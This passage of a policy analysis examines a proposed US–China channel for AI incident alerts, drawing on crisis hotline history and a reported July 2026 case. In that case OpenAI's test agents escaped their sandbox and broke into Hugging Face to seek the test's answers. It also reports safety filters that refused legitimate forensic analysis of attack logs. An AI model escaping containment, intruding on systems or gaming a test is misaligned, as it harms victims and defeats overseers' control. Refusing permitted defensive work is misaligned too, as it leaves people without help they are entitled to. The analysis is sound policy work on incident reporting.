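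This position makes sense for a government that wants the flights to stop, since it has little reason to make them safer. But it assumes that the risk of an accident will restrain the Americans, and that risk did not restrain them after 2001. Blair says that the United States suspended its reconnaissance flights for a couple of months and then resumed them with fighter jets close by, so the danger led to more armed aircraft near China's coast.

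Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defence, told the Senate in February 2023 that China opened and closed vital channels to signal whether it was pleased with the United States. In November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin, breaking off military talks for the first time in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

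Chinese officials' lack of authority to answer explains the unanswered calls on the first day in 2001 fairly well, but a wish to send a signal is a better explanation for those in 2023. The difference matters for an AI channel because Xi could authorise duty officers in advance to answer an alert, but no procedure can prevent him from ordering them not to.

### Calls that worked

Most of the cases below come from Freeman and McFarland, and the one from 2009 from Fortune.

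| Year and event | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Clinton called Jiang | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001, aircraft collision | Prueher called the Foreign Ministry | Meeting after 10 to 12 hours |
| 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship | Officials telephoned the Chinese side | Nobody answered; contact after about 24 hours |
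| 2016, Chinese ship seized a US underwater drone | Radio messages asked for its return | The ship acknowledged them, then ignored them |
| 2020, Chinese fear of a US attack before the election | General Mark Milley used the defence link | His counterpart talked to him |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Austin and Milley tried their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023, balloon | Austin used the defence link | Wei declined |

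In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a conflict with China before the American election. Retired officers and scholars in unofficial talks told the Pentagon about this fear. With that information, Milley, the most senior US military officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that the US would not start a conflict.

Freeman and McFarland compare this call with Austin's. In 2020 Beijing thought an attack might be coming and wanted to know what Washington intended, whereas in 2023 the US had already shot down the balloon. One success and one refusal are weak evidence, but they suggest that Chinese officials are more willing to talk when they need information. They would need a warning that an American AI agent was still moving through Chinese networks, while an explanation a week after the damage would be more like Austin's call.

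Contact has usually resumed after a break. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2022 to restart the talks that China had cut off over Pelosi's visit, although the balloon interrupted the recovery three months later. The two militaries were meeting again a year after the balloon affair began to fade.

### The unsigned military memorandum

The latest attempt to improve the military lines began before Xi's visit to Washington. The Star reported on 20 September that officials had been discussing better channels (*China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties*, 2026). According to the Chinese list of outcomes, reported by Xinhua, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

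The US–China crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officers and officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Washington calls the group annual, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry counted this meeting as the fourth. The two sides created the group in 2020, so it would have been the seventh if they had met every year.

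The Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported on 15 November that the two sides hoped to agree on the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit, but that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. Trump and Xi met there four days later, but by early December there was still no public evidence that the memorandum had been signed.

Washington was therefore responsible for at least some of this delay. The two militaries have also worked on crisis communication for more than twenty years and have existing lines and staff to build on. The officials setting up the AI channel have no such lines or staff, so they will probably need longer.

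### Would economic officials answer?

One argument for using Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng is that they talk often. He Lifeng is also senior enough to take a message to Xi, unlike Sedney's contacts on the defence link. When Beijing retaliated for Pelosi's visit in August 2022, it cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact. These included military talks and cooperation against cross-border crime, the field that the cybercrime hotline serves, but no economic talks. Beijing might well have closed an AI channel that week if either country's defence or law enforcement officials had run it.

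The 2001 crisis offers a small precedent. One of Jiang's aides had warned Prueher that the Foreign Ministry would not always pass on his views accurately, and had named two people close to Jiang who could. One was Liu Mingkang, the president of the Bank of China, who was useful because of his closeness to Jiang, whatever his post. Prueher had tea with both men before the crisis, then used these contacts during the negotiations when he thought his message was not getting through. They helped him bargain over several days but did not get him an answer on the first morning.

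Economic officials can also be slow to answer when the dispute is about trade. In October 2025, Greer said that Washington had asked for a call after learning of new Chinese controls on rare earths, and that Beijing had put it off. The two sides were in contact again within days, quick for a trade dispute but far too slow for an AI agent out of control in a power grid. The channel would be least dependable during a tariff dispute, and the tariff truce is due to expire in January.

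An alert sent to He Lifeng's office would still have to reach people who could act on it. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2009 that China's Foreign Ministry was probably not informed at the start of naval incidents. The Washington Times (2020) reported that during the 2009 standoff at sea, American calls still went from the Pacific command to the embassy in Beijing, then to the Foreign Ministry. A vice premier for trade may know just as little about a faulty military AI system, and the armed forces may feel no more bound by his promises than they did by the Foreign Ministry's in 2001.

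On balance, economic officials are more likely to answer than military ones, at least about civilian incidents and while trade relations are calm. The seatbelt argument is also weaker for AI because Chinese companies are building frontier models close behind the Americans, so a warning line would protect both countries' risky conduct. Still, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, Beijing could see a prompt call reporting an accident as an attempt to escape the consequences.

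The design of the notification system could ease the problem of authority. In most of the failed cases, US officials wanted to speak to a senior person by phone, but a notification only has to reach someone who will read it and pass it on. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text line on which the recipient can confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. A junior Chinese officer could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything, and engineers could start closing the affected systems while the leadership decided what to say.

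Warnings from Beijing to Washington would be harder to speed up. If there were an accident at a laboratory in Hangzhou, the company, the city government and several regulators might each send the capital a different account, as officials on Hainan did in 2001. Beijing would want to reconcile these accounts before telling a rival anything. An early notice would still need approval, but approval would be easier if the mechanism accepted provisional facts, as the nuclear accident convention does.

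Freeman and McFarland also recommend a nonpolitical American coordinator for relations with China, who would stay in the post when administrations change. The AI channel, by contrast, depends on a Treasury secretary who will probably leave with Trump. Permanent staff could at least exchange routine messages and learn who is at the other end. Prompt replies to those messages would not prove that the channel works, because Sedney's test calls also got through.

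## A worked example: the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies are American, and Washington had no incident channel with Beijing at the time. But the companies' accounts are precise enough to show what a warning could have contained and how soon Washington could have sent it.

### What happened in July 2026

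OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and confined them to a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public with more safeguards.

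| Date (UTC) | Event | Time from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the open internet | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 4.38 a.m. | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems | Start |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | About 1 day |
| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends | 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement | 5 days |
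| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to investigate | 8 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 days |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. They took credentials, four private code repositories and some private data, including test material. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on the platform. The agents also used four accounts at other services, according to OpenAI's public statement (2026), updated on 28 July.

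It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Its announcement, published on a Thursday, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests Saturday. Both could be right if an automatic alarm went off on Saturday and staff acted on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day.

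OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data.

The first known report to a government therefore came from the victim. Hugging Face did not say which agency it contacted or when, but CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters report, says Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI told it about the agents. At that stage Hugging Face could report only that unknown AI agents had attacked it. It is unclear when OpenAI informed the US government. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether it had done so, and in its later account of its initial response OpenAI named several companies but no government agency.

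### The Chinese model that helped the defenders

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading models available only through their developers' services, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company.

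Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described this intrusion to the UN Security Council in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* that Delangue's team used a version of GLM-5.2 adapted by Nvidia. Delangue concluded that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself".

Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his business depends on open-source AI (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), may have one too. Hugging Face was more cautious in its original announcement, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also described GLM-5.2 as a tool for investigating the intrusion. A Chinese state newspaper went further in its headline, which credited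 the model with helping to "rein in" the agent.

The refusals were still a failure, and they make it harder to divide models into safe American ones and dangerous Chinese ones. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it used to investigate an American model. A notification could include a request for help as well as a warning, although Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to download GLM-5.2.

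### What the law required

OpenAI had no clear duty to tell any government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

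According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), these laws and a similar one in Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion met all these conditions. On 10 August, a California official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

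Other definitions are wider. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, classifies the case as an AI incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same facts amounted to a reportable incident.

OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would not have required a report of the intrusion either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require reports only of events outside "structured testing", and this intrusion began in a test.

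China's rules set shorter deadlines, but they cover cybersecurity incidents in general. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other companies must report one to the provincial cyberspace office within four. A company that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. The duty applies when the damage reaches a certain level, for example a leak of personal data on more than a million people or losses above 5 million yuan, so a break-in like this one might fall below the Chinese threshold as well.

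The next table shows when each deadline would have expired if, hypothetically, all three rules had covered OpenAI's case. In one column, the deadlines run from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. In the other, they run from 20 July, when staff linked this to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Rule | Time allowed | Counting from 5 July | Counting from 20 July |
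|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| China, most companies | 4 hours | 5 July | 20 July |

Thirteen days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and OpenAI's public statement, which is less time than California allows for a report. But a shorter deadline counted from 20 July would not have helped much. The agents had left Hugging Face's systems a week earlier, so even an immediate report would have been too late to limit the damage there.

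If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on 5 July within 72 hours, the deadline would have been 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet and three days before they entered Hugging Face. Instead, the company repaired what it thought was the problem and resumed testing on 7 July. One of its teams had already seen agents using forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June staff who investigated another alert decided that the test could continue. A reporting requirement triggered by escape from a test environment would have covered these events, but one triggered by damage would not.

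### A hypothetical notification from Washington

Suppose the incident channel had been open in July 2026 and had required each government to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, as Bessent described in November. Every step that follows is hypothetical.

Hugging Face would notice the intrusion first, by 13 July, but would not know who the attacker was. OpenAI would discover on 20 July that its models were responsible, and would then have to tell the federal government. Under a 72-hour rule, it could wait until 23 July, two days after it actually told the public. If the duty came from a state law, the report would go to state officials instead. California law lets those officials pass reports to the federal government, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security.

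Someone in Washington would then have to decide whether the incident met the trigger. An American model's attack on an American company might not have counted under Bessent's September wording, which referred to national security. But it probably would have counted as a "serious" incident, since OpenAI called it unprecedented. The person deciding would need to understand OpenAI's evidence and connect it with the report Hugging Face had already made to the FBI. No published agreement or law assigns that job to anyone.

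If that official acted on the day OpenAI found the link, the message to Beijing might read as follows.

> *Hypothetical message, 20 July 2026.* An American company was testing AI agents when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, another American company, between 11 and 13 July. We believe this was an accident. Hugging Face has removed the agents from its systems. The developer is still shutting down the tests and checking whether the agents reached other organisations. Anyone with a Hugging Face account should replace their access credentials. We will send an update within 48 hours.

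The message doesn't explain how the agents got in or identify the developer or the model. It is provisional because OpenAI was still learning what had happened. The company did not finish shutting down most work with the research model and related models until 23 July, and on 29 July it found another version running.

Beijing could have used the message to warn Chinese developers that publish on Hugging Face, including Z.ai, and ask them to check that nobody had altered their models. If Washington had added a list of the internet addresses the agents had used, Chinese engineers could have searched their own networks for those addresses. But on 16 July Hugging Face publicly advised its users to replace their credentials, and on 21 July OpenAI identified itself as the agents' developer. By 23 July, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published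 in *Global Times*, had quoted Chinese experts on the lessons of the incident. In this case, the channel would have informed Beijing one day before the newspapers did.

The intrusion would have mattered far more if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in traces of the attack. Chinese investigators who found the same name on 13 July could reasonably have concluded that an American company was attacking China, perhaps with the US government's approval. Washington could not have warned them, because even OpenAI did not know about the intrusion then.

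Beijing could, however, have used the channel to ask about the intrusion. Washington would have passed the question to OpenAI, whose staff might then have searched their records several days before the alert of 19 July. When a developer doesn't know what its agents are doing, a duty to answer questions is more useful than a duty to notify. Asking has a drawback too, since Beijing would have to admit that someone had penetrated a Chinese network.

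The victim of such an incident could realistically be foreign. Mission Local writes that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, an incident the public did not hear about until months later.

### The same accident at a Chinese laboratory

Now suppose that the agents belonged to a developer in Hangzhou and the victim was still Hugging Face. Hugging Face would detect the intrusion and tell the FBI, as before. The Chinese developer would have to discover that its own agents were responsible, and there is no reason to expect it to do so faster than OpenAI did.

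If the agents had also compromised the developer's own network, as OpenAI's did, and the damage was serious enough, the company would have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. That office would then have one hour to pass the most serious cases to the national regulator. Officials in Beijing could therefore know about the accident the same day, while an American developer under New York's law would still have more than two days left to report it.

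Most of the delay would probably come afterwards. The regulator would have to inform whoever ran the channel, possibly Vice Premier He Lifeng's office, and the leadership would have to approve a message to Washington. Given how Beijing has handled calls during past crises, that could take days unless an officer already had permission to send a short provisional notice.

The developer would also have less freedom to help the victims directly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the link. Since 2021, Chinese rules have barred companies from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. So the developer could tell Hugging Face about a flaw in Hugging Face's own software, but it could not tell other American companies that they were exposed to a flaw in another maker's software.

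Without the message from Beijing, American investigators would have evidence of a large intrusion by AI agents from China and would have to consider whether the Chinese state was behind it. If the message arrived, Washington could compare it with Hugging Face's report to the FBI. Investigators might not believe Beijing's explanation, but they could test it against the agents' recorded actions. An accident would be more plausible if the agents had searched mainly for the answers to a hacking test than if they had searched for government secrets.

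OpenAI's case was easy in one respect, because the research model existed only inside the company and OpenAI could stop using it and lock away the copies. If a Chinese developer had already published its model's weights, the sender of an honest message would have to say that other copies were still in use.

### Reasons to report late or vaguely

The most obvious reason for silence is that anyone who reads a full report learns how to repeat the attack. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use. If Washington had described those flaws to Beijing before the software's maker fixed them, Chinese hackers could have used them. When rapid reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the incident ends or when officials ask for it. That would suit the channel, because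 the recipient mostly needs to know at once that something has happened, whether it is still going on and what to protect.

Delangue went much further, asking the Security Council for mandatory sharing of agents' full traces, the complete records of what they did. Both engineers and attackers could learn a great deal from these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests that companies keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request. Two rival governments could each examine the logs themselves and send each other their conclusions, which the recipient would have to take on trust.

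Blame is a harder problem, because it gives companies good reason to disclose slowly and in general terms. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing when its agents escaped, and California's attorney general later announced an investigation. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23 pages Hugging Face published in late July with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI published 37 pages a month later and allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour, but they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the incident or repaired the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that they could examine only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the review left out the warning signs in May.

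Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could anonymise and combine their reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats anonymity as one of the main design choices. Anonymity works well in aviation, where NASA has collected reports from pilots since 1976 and removes the pilots' names. But there are many thousands of pilots and only a few companies that could have built OpenAI's research model, so Beijing could guess the developer from almost any description.

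The other half of the aviation system looks more useful. Pilots who promptly report an unintended violation can avoid a penalty, unless it led to an accident. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have been protected for reporting what it found on 5 July, but not for the break-in that followed. A government could offer its AI companies the same protection to encourage them to report escapes while there is still time to prevent harm.

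Companies also worry that notifications will expose their secrets. A detailed notification would have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills, and something about what it could do. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which helps keep them from competitors and journalists, but the law does not bind Beijing. The practical solution is to leave such details out, as the hypothetical message does. Beijing would lose little, because it can protect Chinese networks without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

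Fear of false alarms may also discourage notification. An official who alerts a rival to something trivial looks foolish, and a government that receives many such alerts may stop reading them. OpenAI's staff faced a small version of this problem on 27 June, when they let the test continue. Under the procedure the company has since adopted, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Governments could adopt a similar rule, sending a provisional warning when they cannot quickly rule out a serious escape and withdrawing it if it proves wrong.

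OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim deserves some caution, because a monitor is easier to design for a past incident than for the next one. If OpenAI is right, a provisional warning could have gone out by 10 July, before there was any damage to report. The drawback of warning this early is that Beijing would also receive warnings about escapes that ended harmlessly.
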